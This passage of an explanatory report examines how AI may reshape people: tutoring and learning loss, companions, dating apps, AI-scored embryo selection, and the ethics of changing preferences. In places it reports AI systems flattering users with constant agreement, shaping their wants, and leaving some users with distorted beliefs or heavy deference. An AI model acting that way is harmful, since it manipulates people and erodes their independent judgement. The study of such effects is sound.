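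Teachers and parents had little reason to suspect AI. Each teacher usually saw only one subject, where a fall of this size is not very rare, and parents saw good homework. The estimated effect on the county's average exam score was only 3.4 per cent by June 2024, because few pupils had started using AI, but it reached 9.9 per cent a year later.

### How far to trust the Chinese result

The comparison of monthly exam results has a fairly strong design. Before pupils started using AI, their scores were almost the same as those of non-users and were moving in parallel with them. Users' scores then fell about as much in exams shared by all the county's schools, so teachers making their own exams easier or harder cannot explain the fall. Scores fell by 30 per cent among pupils who used AI for five hours or more a week, and by 5 per cent among those who used it for an hour or less.

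However, pupils chose when to start using AI. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes points out that a parent leaving home to find work could both push a child towards AI and lower the child's marks. The matching earlier trends don't rule out a sudden shock of this kind. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five pupils who weren't using AI had a comparable fall in scores over six months. Such shocks are therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect. Pupils also reported their starting dates from memory, though teachers told them to check their registration dates.

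The entrance exam results are weaker evidence. Pupils took each exam only once, so the researchers could not check whether the scores of users and non-users had been moving in parallel. The finding that the damage takes two years also comes from comparing pupils who had started using AI at different times. Those with two years of use had started by mid-2023, when few pupils used AI, and may have been unusual. The average loss across all users was only 5 to 7 per cent. On the monthly exams, though, early users had not lost much more than pupils with six months of use. This fits the explanation that entrance exam scores fell more slowly because those exams also covered material learned before pupils began using AI.

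The size of the effect is hard to explain. The 20 per cent fall in scores equals 1.4 standard deviations, which Demombynes calls extraordinarily large. Averaging scores across subjects reduces their variation, which inflates this figure, but the loss in mathematics alone was 0.84 standard deviations. Yet pupils saved only 5 to 6 per cent of their weekly study time on the measured homework. The effect may be so large partly because pupils also used AI for other schoolwork, or because homework teaches more per hour than lessons do. The study is good evidence that unsupervised AI use harmed learning in this county, but studies elsewhere need to confirm the size of the harm.

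American data support the explanation that pupils were handing their work to AI. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) found that the time college students spent on mathematics problems that AI can easily solve fell by 26.9 per cent over nearly three years. The drop disappeared among students working under supervision.

The harm may also be shrinking. The estimated loss after five months of use fell from about 25 per cent in early 2023 to 16 per cent in June 2025, perhaps because pupils or teachers adapted. Cognitive Resonance's *The 50 Percent Problem* warns that AI agents can now complete whole assignments with less student involvement, which could reverse that improvement.

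### The case for tutors where teachers are scarce

A pupil with a good teacher may be worse off asking a chatbot instead, but one whose teacher has 60 others to look after, or who has no teacher for a subject, may have nobody else to ask. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial in eleven Ghanaian schools, where two sessions a week with a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp produced gains of about 0.36 standard deviations. Demombynes cites a gain of 0.31 in Nigeria, where teachers guided pupils' use of an AI assistant in after-school English classes. Some of the Nigerian gain may have come from the extra lessons.

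AI tutors can also adjust to each pupil's level. Forked Lightning, a newsletter, describes Indian classrooms where pupils span five or six grade levels in knowledge. Mindspark, a personalised program that is not a chatbot, raised scores there by about 0.2 standard deviations in a large trial. Intensive human tutoring often achieves more but can cost several thousand dollars per pupil per year, whereas the Khanmigo programme cost about $15. At that price, even a small benefit may be worthwhile.

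Most of these gains come from structured sessions, often with a teacher present, and do not show what happens when pupils use a chatbot alone at home. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence in Action in Latin America's Schools* (2026) describes a randomised trial under way in Peru that tests how to design AI tutors that build lasting skills.

### El Salvador's national programme

El Salvador's programme began with ten schools in 2024, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026). More than 1,000 public schools now take part, and in September 2026 the government said it expected to include every public school within 18 months. The tutors use tools from several companies, including Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The programme also includes teacher training, new materials and better connectivity, according to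 El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education*.

In June 2026, 1,198 pupils from 171 pilot schools in El Salvador took PISA for Schools, a version of the OECD's international PISA test. Their results were similar to the German and Swedish averages in the main 2022 test. El Salvador's national averages in 2025 ranged from 346 to 385 points across the three subjects, more than 100 points below Germany's.

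This comparison is weak evidence about the tutors because the pupils who used them were not a representative sample. The government chose schools with basic infrastructure, internet access, trained teachers and communities ready for the change, according to El Salvador in English's *Nayib Bukele* (2026). The pupils were volunteers, according to Bitcoin News. A national PISA average, by contrast, comes from a sample that represents all eligible pupils, as Education International's *What you need to know about PISA 2025* explains.

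Suppose well-equipped schools already scored 60 points above the national average, and volunteers scored 50 points above their classmates. The pilot pupils would then be 110 points ahead even if the tutors had no effect. The OECD originally set the PISA scale so that 100 points equalled one standard deviation among pupils in its member countries. The tutoring gains in Ghana and Nigeria were about a third of a standard deviation, so it would be surprising if AI explained most of the gap.

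El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, says officials did not select schools for their academic results, but schools with good infrastructure and trained teachers tend to have better results anyway. He also accepts that the data cannot isolate AI's effect, partly because teacher attendance rose during the pilot (El Salvador in English, 2026). He plans to use national assessments to see whether the gains spread. These assessments will be more informative than the pilot if officials also have earlier scores for the same schools and a comparison group that starts later.

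### Estonia's national programme

Estonia's AI Leap programme began in September 2025 under the Ministry of Education, working with technology entrepreneurs. It planned to reach about 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 in its first year, then expand to vocational schools and the next year's grade 10, according to Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025). Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that teachers got access to ChatGPT and Gemini before their pupils did, and that 71 per cent had activated their accounts by March 2026. In November 2026, Eurydice announced that the programme was expanding across general and vocational schools.

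By May 2026, more than 20,000 Estonian pupils and 4,600 teachers were using a version of ChatGPT for schools, according to OpenAI (2026). AI Leap, the University of Tartu and Stanford University are studying its effects on learning together with OpenAI, which has promised to publish the findings. The universities' involvement should make the evaluation more credible, but OpenAI is helping to evaluate its own product. Activated accounts and regular use show only that the programme has reached people. Since it reached whole year groups at once, researchers may struggle to find similar pupils without access for comparison.

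### How dependence could become a learned trait

Dependence could reinforce itself, because a pupil who lets AI do the work gets less practice, finds the next topic harder and has more reason to ask for help. Strömberg and colleagues similarly argue that outsourcing homework may make later material harder to absorb. But the Tennessee pupils mostly ignored a tutor that would not give them answers, so access to AI does not by itself make people dependent on it.

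The habit could spread because pupils compete. In its essay, Cognitive Resonance says students don't want to be "played for chumps" by classmates who get better marks with AI, so even those who would rather work without it may feel forced to use it. The habit could then pass to the next generation through parents who never learned to work through a difficult problem, or through teachers who relied on AI in their own training and expect less of their pupils. Its passing between generations is speculation, since the oldest pupils in the Chinese study have only just left school.

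People have long depended on tools, and dropping some skills can be reasonable. Someone who cannot do long division loses little if a calculator is always available, and an exam taken without AI may test a skill that few people will need. The case is weaker for dropping reading, reasoning and basic mathematics, because people need these to learn other things and to judge whether an AI's answer makes sense. Pupils who stop working things out for themselves would also have less of the independent experience that corrects people's values in the DeepMind model.

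### Skills are not values

Losing a skill differs from preference drift, because a pupil may do badly in an exam and still want to think independently. None of the tutoring trials described here reports whether pupils' opinions or tastes changed. The nearest evidence is on motivation. Liu and colleagues found that some adults gave up sooner after using AI, while Contractor and Reyes found that enjoyment of studying was 13 per cent higher among students with AI. Neither result shows a lasting change in whether people want to think for themselves.

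There are reasons to check whether AI tutors change pupils' values. Chinese textbooks shifted students' political attitudes, and biased writing assistants have shifted adults' opinions within minutes. In the Chinese AI study, politics and geography scores were among those that fell most. Pupils who know less about politics may be easier to persuade, but exam scores do not measure their beliefs. The researchers in China and Tennessee followed pupils long enough to look for a change in values, and could have started by asking them a few questions, before and after, about their opinions and about working alone.

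## How AI could affect who is born

AI could affect which people are born, as well as those already alive, whom it affects through tutors and hiring software. It could influence whom people choose as partners, how many children they have, and which embryos doctors implant after in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the fertilisation of eggs in a laboratory. Companies already sell rankings of embryos, and anyone can check the arithmetic behind their claims. The effects on choice of partner and family size are mostly conjecture.

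Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist at UNSW Sydney, published the review *How Might Artificial Intelligence Influence Human Evolution?* in 2024. It covers the everyday use of AI rather than extinction or enslavement, according to Neuroscience News' *How AI Could Shape Human Evolution in Subtle Yet Profound Ways*. Brooks predicts that human brains will shrink faster, and that selection will act on attention spans, personality and susceptibility to mood disorders. He calls much of this speculation, and expects the genetic effects to be small compared with the effects on people's lives and on culture.

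In an essay published by Worldcrunch, Brooks compares AI's possible effect on human evolution to the domestication of dogs. People drove away or killed the more reactive wolves that came near them, which unintentionally made later generations calmer. AI could similarly favour smaller brains by relieving people of the need to remember things. Smaller brains would make births safer, but people would depend on access to the AI. *Pan-Evo*, an article on the evolution of information, makes a similar prediction but adds that gene variants for small brains are usually rare and recessive, so selection might take thousands of generations to make them much more common.

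### Whom people meet and choose

Dating apps use software to decide which profiles each user sees. Michael Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) found that about 39 per cent of American heterosexual couples who got together in 2017 had met online, but this doesn't show what the software contributed. Samantha Joel and colleagues (2017) tested whether machine learning could use long questionnaires to predict attraction between speed daters. The models could partly predict who was choosy and who was popular, but not which two people would particularly like each other. So matching software may do more to affect who gets noticed than to find compatible couples.

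Pairing people differently changes how much families differ, not the average of the population. If m is the correlation between partners on some trait, and σ² is the trait's variance, the variance of the parents' average is:

σ²(1 + m)/2

If apps sorted people by education strongly enough to raise the correlation between partners from 0.4 to 0.6, the standard deviation of the parents' average education would rise by 7 per cent. No study has shown that apps have had such an effect.

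AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or lover, could affect whether people look for a partner at all. Brian Willoughby and colleagues (2025) found that 19 per cent of American adults had chatted with an AI that simulated a romantic partner. Brooks thinks such systems are "likely already affecting mating success", but nobody has measured this. Bruni (2026), in *Artificial companions shape embodied desire and human attraction*, suggests that users turn to a companion for reassurance, feel better and come back, until constant attention and agreement start to seem like the standard for intimacy. A human partner may then seem disappointing. Bruni presents this as a hypothesis, without data, and notes that people can also rehearse difficult conversations with a companion, which might help their relationships.

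### How many children people have

Mass media can influence how many children people have. Eliana La Ferrara and colleagues (2012) found that women in parts of Brazil that received the Globo television network, whose soap operas showed small families, had fewer children than women elsewhere. An AI companion or assistant that people talk to every day could plausibly influence family size too.

Fewer births would change the gene pool only if people with some gene variants had fewer children than people without them. Augustine Kong and colleagues (2017) measured such a change in 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. People with more of the variants associated with long education had fewer children, and the average genetic score for education fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. Meanwhile, Icelanders spent far longer in school, so social change easily outweighed the genetic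 change.

An example with invented numbers suggests that AI companions would also change the population slowly. Suppose 10 per cent of people have no children because they prefer an AI companion, and these people average half a standard deviation above the population mean in introversion. The others, who become the parents, then average about 0.056 standard deviations below the mean. With a heritability of 0.4, the breeder's equation predicts that average introversion would fall by 0.022 standard deviations per generation, or one standard deviation in about 1,200 years.

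*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes how people and their devices could evolve together. If parents copied their device's algorithms to their children's devices, each child would inherit both genes and an AI. Combinations of genes and AI that led to more children would spread, and over time people and devices might come to depend on each other. Rainey thinks a society could engineer this deliberately and worries about malicious use. But the process requires lasting differences between families' AI systems, which present products hardly provide. Many people replace their devices every few years, and a company's update usually reaches rich and poor families, large and small, at about the same time.

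### How AI helps to choose embryos

Clinics have long judged embryos by how they look under a microscope, and software can now grade images of them. In a trial with 1,066 patients, Peter Illingworth and colleagues (2024) found that 46.5 per cent became pregnant when software chose the embryo and 48.2 per cent when embryologists did. The software took about a tenth of the time, but the trial couldn't rule out that using it lowered the pregnancy rate by more than five percentage points. These systems look for embryos likely to produce a pregnancy and don't assess the future child's abilities.

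Genetic scoring is meant to predict the child's traits. Researchers compare the DNA of many adults with their health, height or test results, and give each common gene variant a weight according to how strongly it is associated with the trait. A person's or embryo's score is the sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Here w is the weight of a variant and x is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2). Such scores differ from tests for single-gene diseases. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) gives the example of sickle cell anaemia, which people develop if they have a specific mutation in their HBB genes.

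Martschenko and Trejo (2026) name four companies that offer genetic scoring of embryos: Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus. In October 2025, Nucleus launched nine models for conditions including some cancers and Alzheimer's disease, according to Axios' *Startup to use AI to assess disease risk in embryos* (2025). The company now also predicts height, body mass index, hair and eye colour, and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*.

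Nucleus's newest set of AI models is called Vitruvian. InfoVaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026) reports the company's claim that it trained the models on data from more than a million people and that they analyse more than seven million genetic markers. A couple can send data on up to about 20 embryos. The models score each one, and the parents choose which to implant.

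### How much the best embryo gains

If parents choose the highest-scoring of n embryos, the expected gain over a random embryo from the same couple is about:

E_n · r · σ/√2

E_n is how far, on average, the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean, in standard deviations (1.16 for five draws). The term r is the correlation between score and trait in the population, which is the square root of the share of variation the score explains. The term σ is the trait's standard deviation, which is 15 points for IQ. The formula divides by √2 because full siblings' scores have only about half the variance of scores in the whole population.

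For five embryos and a score that explains 10 per cent of the variation in IQ, r is 0.316, so the expected gain is 1.16 × 0.316 × 15/1.414, or about 3.9 IQ points. Siblings' IQs differ so much for reasons the score doesn't capture that the chosen child would still have a lower IQ than a random sibling about four times in ten.

| Embryos | Score explains 5% | Score explains 10% | Score explains 20% |
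| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.3 points | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 2.8 points | 3.9 points | 5.5 points |
| 10 | 3.7 points | 5.2 points | 7.3 points |
| 20 | 4.4 points | 6.3 points | 8.9 points |

If 5 per cent of births involved a choice among five embryos with the 10 per cent score, the population's average IQ would rise by 0.05 × 3.9, or about 0.2 points per generation. Even this would require much more IVF, which accounted for about 2.6 per cent of American births in 2023. In many countries, average IQ scores rose by about three points per decade during much of the twentieth century, or eight points per generation, for reasons that had little to do with genes. This supports Brooks's judgement that cultural effects will be larger.

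Gains within a small group could be larger than the average. If the same families selected embryos in every generation and intermarried, their gains could add up to almost 20 points in five generations, assuming the scores stayed equally accurate. D'Agostino points out in *Optimized Offspring* (2026) that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford.

### What the companies claim

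The example's 10 per cent is within the range of current scores. In *Long-term Health and Human Capital Effects of Early-Life Economic Conditions* (2025), scores for education, wages, fluid intelligence and height explained between 2.7 and 16.8 per cent of the variation.

But a score that works across a population may work less well between siblings. A variant can seem to raise IQ only because it is common in well-off families. Siblings share a family, so this part of the score doesn't help in choosing between them. Companies therefore need to check their predictions on pairs of siblings, as Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains. If the correlation were 30 per cent lower within families, the gain in the example would fall from 3.9 to 2.7 points.

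Older estimates put the gain at around 3 points. *Embryo selection*, an essay that models the process in detail, calculated this figure for choosing the best of ten embryos with the scores available in 2016. *The “Smarter” Babies of Silicon Valley* cites a similar average gain from work by Karavani and colleagues. *Embryo selection* put the upper limit for scores based on common variants at about 9 points. Astral Codex Ten reports that Herasight's predictor gives a gain of 6 to 9 points, which would be plausible for a patient with many embryos and a score that explained about 20 per cent of the variation between people.

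Nucleus claims a gain of up to 14 IQ points. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* describes the figure as a projected difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos. If this is the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos, the score would have to explain about 19 per cent of the variation in IQ. But few parents would otherwise have picked the lowest-scoring embryo, and the gain over a random one would be only about 7 points. A gain of 14.3 points over a random embryo would require a score that explained 77 per cent of the variation, far more than *Embryo selection* describes as possible with common variants.

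The computational biologist Lior Pachter objects to another of the company's figures, a gain of 10.8 points. According to InfoVaticana, Pachter says it assumes that people don't choose partners with similar cognitive traits, although they do. When similar people have children together, families differ more from one another, and differences between siblings make up a smaller share of the total variation. Dividing by √2 then overstates the differences between embryos.

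On 11 September 2026, the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body recommended that Nucleus Genomics change advertisements suggesting it could identify the embryo with the highest IQ. The body also found that the company had exaggerated how accurately it could predict disease risk, height and eye colour, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). Nucleus said it would appeal.

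### What professional bodies advise

Professional bodies oppose even the medical use of these scores for now. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not offer them to patients. ASRM (2025) would allow their use only in research supervised by an ethics board. Its ethics opinion, *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), adds that choosing traits such as height or intelligence is outside the scope of reproductive medicine. In 2024, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics also advised against clinical use, according to Medical Xpress' *Statement on safety and efficacy of polygenic risk score assessment* (2024). ESHRE, the European fertility society, calls predictions for individuals "highly unreliable".

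They argue in part that a large percentage reduction in risk can be a tiny benefit. In ASRM's example, selection might reduce the risk of type 1 diabetes by 35 per cent, but since only 0.34 per cent of Americans have the disease, this would spare about one child in 800. In *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021) calculated that choosing the embryo with the lowest risk helps much more than only rejecting embryos with very high risk.

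The calculated benefits tend to be best cases. Many patients have few usable embryos, and the highest-scoring one may fail to implant. Predictions are also less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original study participants, as Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* acknowledges. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a study of breast cancer scores, found that embryos chosen by score and those chosen by ordinary quality grading typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking.

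These objections mostly concern weak evidence, and better data could answer some of them. But a prediction about Alzheimer's disease or adult intelligence takes decades to check, so a company may satisfy its customers long before anyone knows whether its rankings were right.

### Where harm could enter

A gene often affects several traits (pleiotropy), so ASRM warns that choosing an embryo for one trait could change others, as selection for flat faces changed dogs' airways. Suppose selection for IQ slightly raised children's liability to a mental illness, by 0.06 standard deviations. If the illness normally affects 1 per cent of people, it would affect about 1.2 per cent of the selected children. No family or clinic could notice this increase. Researchers would need to follow about 50,000 selected children and 50,000 others, possibly for decades, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting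 it.

Many parents could also follow the same ranking, so a mistake in the score would affect every family that relied on it. Embryo selection would still reduce genetic diversity far less than popular sires do in dogs, because each couple would choose among its own embryos. A company that combined health, height and IQ into one overall score would have to decide how much each counts, and busy parents might accept its weights, which would then work rather like a breed standard.

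Parents' tastes could cause harm even if the predictions were perfect. In a survey described in Harvard Medical School's *Study Reveals Mixed Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF*, almost three-quarters of American adults supported screening embryos for the risk of disease or other conditions, but only about a third approved of predicting traits unrelated to disease. Jonathan Anomaly, who works for Herasight, says in diyhpl.us' *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?* that most parents don't simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. Varied tastes would limit the effect on the population. If many parents asked the same chatbot for advice, their tastes might become more alike, though no study has tested this.

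### Sex selection

Parents have already changed a whole population by choosing children according to a shared preference. Without selection, about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls. In South Korea, many parents wanted a son, and ultrasound had made it easy to learn a fetus's sex. The ratio there rose from about 105 in 1980 to 116.5 in 1990, and among third children in the early 1990s it was about 200. China's ratio reached roughly 118 in the mid-2000s.

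Fengqing Chao and colleagues (2019) estimated that sex selection had prevented 23.1 million female births worldwide between 1970 and 2017, including 11.9 million in China and 10.6 million in India. No government had planned this, and in 1987 South Korea banned doctors from revealing a fetus's sex. Each couple made its own choice, but together they left many men without a potential wife.

South Korea's sex ratio at birth had returned almost to normal by 2007, as the preference for sons weakened. A skewed sex ratio can recover quickly because children don't inherit it, so births become balanced again once parents stop selecting. Selection for height or intelligence would change the frequency of gene variants, and those changes would remain after parents stopped. Demographers could also detect a skewed sex ratio within a few years because every birth certificate records sex, but a slightly higher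 risk of mental illness would be much harder to see.

Clinics can also skew the sex ratio by accident. Male embryos tend to develop faster, and embryologists often prefer the most developed ones. A study of IVF births in Australia and New Zealand found that about 54 per cent of babies from single embryos transferred at around five days were boys, compared with 50 per cent from embryos transferred earlier. The higher figure is equivalent to about 117 boys per 100 girls, close to South Korea's peak. Software trained on embryologists' choices or on past pregnancies could learn the same bias.

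### Sperm donors with very many children

Sperm donation shows what can happen when many families choose the same donor. In 2023, a Dutch court banned Jonathan Meijer from donating to any more would-be parents after he had fathered at least 550 children. Dutch guidelines allowed 25 children per donor. The children risk unknowingly starting a relationship with a half-sibling.

Another donor, who gave sperm to a Danish bank, was healthy and passed the screening of the time. But some of his sperm carried a harmful mutation in TP53, a gene that protects against cancer. Children who inherit it have a lifetime cancer risk of up to 90 per cent. In May 2025, the French biologist Edwige Kasper reported on 67 of his children, of whom 23 carried the mutation and 10 had developed cancer. By December, an investigation by European public broadcasters had counted at least 197 children from clinics in 14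 countries, some of whom had already died.

An ordinary genetic test could have missed the mutation because it was absent from most of the donor's body. A limit on the number of children would have reduced the damage even if nobody knew about the mutation. But limits applied country by country, and clinics broke some of them. In Belgium, which allows six families per donor, 38 women had 53 children with his sperm.

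Prospective parents usually choose donors from catalogues, and some egg and sperm banks now offer software that matches faces. If an AI recommended the same few donors to everyone, it could concentrate births among even fewer donors. It could instead spread requests among donors and enforce a limit per donor across countries. Neither effect has been measured, and both would depend on what the bank set the system to maximise.

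### What would make genetic change fast

Genetic change through embryo selection is slow because IVF produces few embryos and each round takes a human generation. Eggs made from stem cells could remove the limit on embryo numbers. With the 10 per cent score, selecting from 100 embryos would raise the gain from 3.9 points to about 8.4, and selecting from 1,000 would raise it to 10.9. Each additional embryo adds less, so better scores would matter too.

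Researchers in Japan produced mouse pups from such eggs in 2016, but human eggs are harder to make. In September 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported a related technique, which puts the nucleus of a skin cell into a donor's egg. About 9 per cent of the 82 resulting eggs developed for five or six days after fertilisation, and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The researchers expected clinical trials to be at least a decade away.

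Repeated selection would remove the second limit as well. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn their cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and choose again, without a child being born in between. Five rounds at 3.9 points each would give almost 20 points if the score stayed accurate, but it would probably become less accurate. The markers in a score often only sit near the variants that matter, and each round of reproduction separates some markers from their variants. Starting from one couple would also mean combining eggs and sperm from siblings, so the laboratory would need embryos from several unrelated couples. The technique depends on making reliable human eggs and sperm from stem cells, so it is further from use than those eggs are.

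Direct editing could introduce variants that neither parent has. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born later, and a court sent the scientist to prison. Editing embryos safely is difficult because the tools can miss some cells or damage DNA away from the target. Many countries ban implanting edited embryos, but several American start-ups announced in 2025 that they were working towards it.

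Editing is closest to being useful for diseases caused by a single gene. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants, and a typical variant associated with education accounts for less than two weeks of schooling. A large change would take many edits, each with a risk of error and side effects. Researchers also often don't know which of several neighbouring variants causes an effect.

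## When changing people's preferences wrongs them

A Pug that has never breathed freely may seem content, and so may people whose wants an AI system has changed. Anyone who thinks a caretaker has wronged such a dog or such people needs a standard other than how satisfied they are.

In *Does breeding a bulldog harm it?*, the philosopher Clare Palmer (2012) imagines a bulldog with poor health, a loving home and a life in which the good outweighs the bad. To harm someone usually means to make them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If the breeder had mated different dogs, a healthier puppy would have been born, but this bulldog would never have existed, so it is hard to say that the breeder made it worse off.

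Palmer also imagines a breeder who sells dogs that die at about two years old, for parents whose children soon tire of pets. The dogs enjoy their short lives, and these families would not have taken any other dog. Most people would find this outrageous, yet no dog is worse off. Palmer shares that reaction and doesn't think the puzzle excuses such breeding. She thinks philosophers still need to explain what is wrong with it.

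### The non-identity problem

The puzzle comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that who a person is seems to depend on which egg and sperm they came from. In one of Parfit's cases, a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child now, although she could give a child a better start if she waited several years. That would have been a different child, so if her child's life is worth living, her decision was not bad for that child. Either the decision wasn't wrong, then, or an action can be wrong without being bad for anyone.

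A few philosophers, including David Boonin, accept that such choices are not wrong. On their view, breeders would do no wrong by producing any animal whose life was barely worth living.

Most others look for a different kind of wrong. One option is to compare whole outcomes instead of individuals. A world with a healthy dog is better than one with a sick dog in its place, even if neither dog is better off. Palmer finds this the most promising explanation for the Bulldog, but it does not help with the short-lived dogs, because the alternative there was no dog at all. If one simply adds up everyone's welfare, it also implies that two trillion people with a welfare of 1 each are a better outcome than ten billion with a welfare of 100 each, because the total is two trillion instead of one trillion, even though everyone in the larger population has a life barely worth living. Parfit called this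 the repugnant conclusion. Comparing only outcomes with the same number of individuals avoids it, but gives no answer when the numbers differ.

Another option is to set a minimum. Bonnie Steinbock argues that parents wrong a child if its life lacks a reasonable prospect of the things that make human lives good, such as learning and relationships. But it is difficult to decide where to set the minimum. Elizabeth Harman proposes comparing an individual with the normal healthy state of its species, but Palmer points out that if short-lived dogs became common enough, a short life would be normal and would no longer count as a harm.

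A choice may also violate someone's rights without leaving them worse off. In Gregory Kavka's example, a couple accepts $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. Parfit replied that a person who is glad to be alive would waive the right in question. Hurley and Weinberg (2015) answer that being glad afterwards shows only that the person is better off existing, not that nobody wronged them.

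Finally, the victim might be a group. A people or a language community outlives its members, so it can be worse off than it would have been even if no individual member is. *Group Non-Identity and Historical Justice* (2024) objects that groups change their identity too. After a long time, the present members may belong to a different group from the one that was wronged. The same objection would apply to a community that AI had reshaped for two centuries.

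### Choosing embryos and changing living people

The non-identity problem applies to embryo selection. Suppose a faulty ranking leads a couple to implant one embryo instead of another, and the child later develops a mental illness. A better ranking would have led the couple to have a different child, so it would not have spared this child the illness. The company could still have wronged the parents by misleading them, and the outcome could still be worse than one with a healthier child. Most people would say that an edited embryo, by contrast, becomes the same person it would have become anyway, so a bad edit harms that person by leaving them worse off than they would have been.

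Palmer describes a similar contrast in laboratory mice. A scientist could breed mice that are prone to cancer, or give healthy mice a drug that makes them equally prone to it. Both groups suffer equally, but only the drugged mice are worse off than they would otherwise have been. Palmer says there seems to be no moral difference between the two cases, which is a reason to care about outcomes as well as who is worse off.

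AI systems that change what living people want are like the scientist with the drug. A child taught by an AI tutor would still have existed with a different teacher, so we can compare the child's life with how it would otherwise have gone.

The problem partly returns over generations. Parfit asked how many of us could truly say that we would still have been born even if railways and cars had never existed. AI assistants could also change who meets whom and when they have children, so people born a century from now may owe their existence to these assistants. Those people could hardly complain that somebody introduced the assistants, but they could complain about how an assistant treated them after they were born, because it could have treated the same person differently.

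### When people stop wanting what they cannot have

A change that could have wronged living people did not necessarily do so, especially if they are happy with the result. Jon Elster discussed this problem in *Sour Grapes* (2016), which first appeared in 1983. In the fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If satisfying wants is what matters, keeping the grapes from the fox does it no harm. But the fox thinks they are sour only because it cannot have them, so its opinion is a poor justification for keeping them away. Elster called preferences formed this way adaptive preferences.

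*Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, an article on young people who rejected higher education, says that Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum worried more about self-abnegation, in which deprived people learn to ask for little. Sen often cited a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Almost half of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, although the widows were probably in no better health. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that such adaptation is a problem for any theory that equates well-being with happiness or with getting what one wants.

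Sen and Nussbaum proposed assessing people's lives by what they are able to do and be. Nussbaum drew up a list of central capabilities, including bodily health and the ability to plan one's own life. Critics worry that the culture of whoever writes such a list will shape it. Nussbaum answers that people should have these capabilities but need not use them. For example, someone who is fasting could choose to eat, unlike someone who is starving.

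Adapting is often sensible, too. A dancer who is injured at thirty and comes to love teaching has not deceived herself. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are fully rational, and that we can tell which ones are by asking how the person appraises them. This test works fairly well for the dancer, but less well when a caretaker has influenced the appraisal as well as the preference.

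The fox also had no caretaker who arranged the vine to make the fox give up. An AI system might both limit what people can have and teach them not to mind. Their satisfaction would then be very weak evidence of how well the system served them. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) makes this point about AI in general, arguing that if a system's own operation produces people's preferences, satisfying them "shapes people rather than serving them".

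### A population that prefers guidance to choice

Suppose children grow up with an assistant that advises them on friends, studies, work and money. Its advice is good, and they make fewer serious mistakes than their grandparents did. By adulthood most of them would rather be told what to do than decide for themselves, and they say they are happy.

Sharma and colleagues found that some users already talk to Claude in this way, telling it "you know better than me" and asking whether to shower or eat first. They stress that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself, since children reasonably defer to their parents. They judge harm by whether people end up with false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. In the imagined population, people's beliefs may be true and their actions may match their values. The dispute is about whether those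 values are really their own, which is hard to settle by looking at one person at one time.

One could ask people beforehand whether they would accept the change. Many adults today would presumably refuse to become so dependent, and if an assistant made them so anyway, their refusal would be a good reason to say it had wronged them. But a three-year-old has no considered opinion to consult. Parents can decide for their children, but by the third generation the parents will have grown up with the assistant too, and it may have shaped their views on dependence.

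Asking beforehand can also fail with adults, because a large change may come in small steps. Suppose a woman agrees every year to hand over a tenth of the decisions she still makes herself. After ten years she makes about 35 of every 100 decisions she used to make. She agreed to each step, yet she might have refused if someone had asked her at the start to give up the other 65. Asking beforehand would also block welcome changes, since people often dislike the idea of a life they later value.

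One could ask them afterwards instead. Kanwal and Tran (2026) include such a requirement in *Constructive Alignment*, called reflective endorsement. They would judge everything that happened by the preferences the person has at the end, and allow an AI's behaviour only if the person's dissatisfaction stays below a set limit. The person is dissatisfied if they would have preferred some readily available alternative. This is a sensible way to catch changes that people come to regret, but the population that prefers guidance would pass easily, and so would an otherwise identical population that had grown up making its own decisions. Each would approve of its own upbringing, so asking them cannot show which upbringing was better.

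Real conversations suggest that people regret some kinds of influence much more readily than others. Claude users who regretted sending messages it had written often said so at once, but Sharma and colleagues found that most of those who had acted on distorted beliefs still held them. Asking people afterwards whether they regret an influence therefore works best for harms they can still recognise, and worst when the influence has changed the beliefs and values they would need to recognise the harm. Besides asking people afterwards, Kanwal and Tran want people's changing values to rest on accurate beliefs and to be protected from manipulation.

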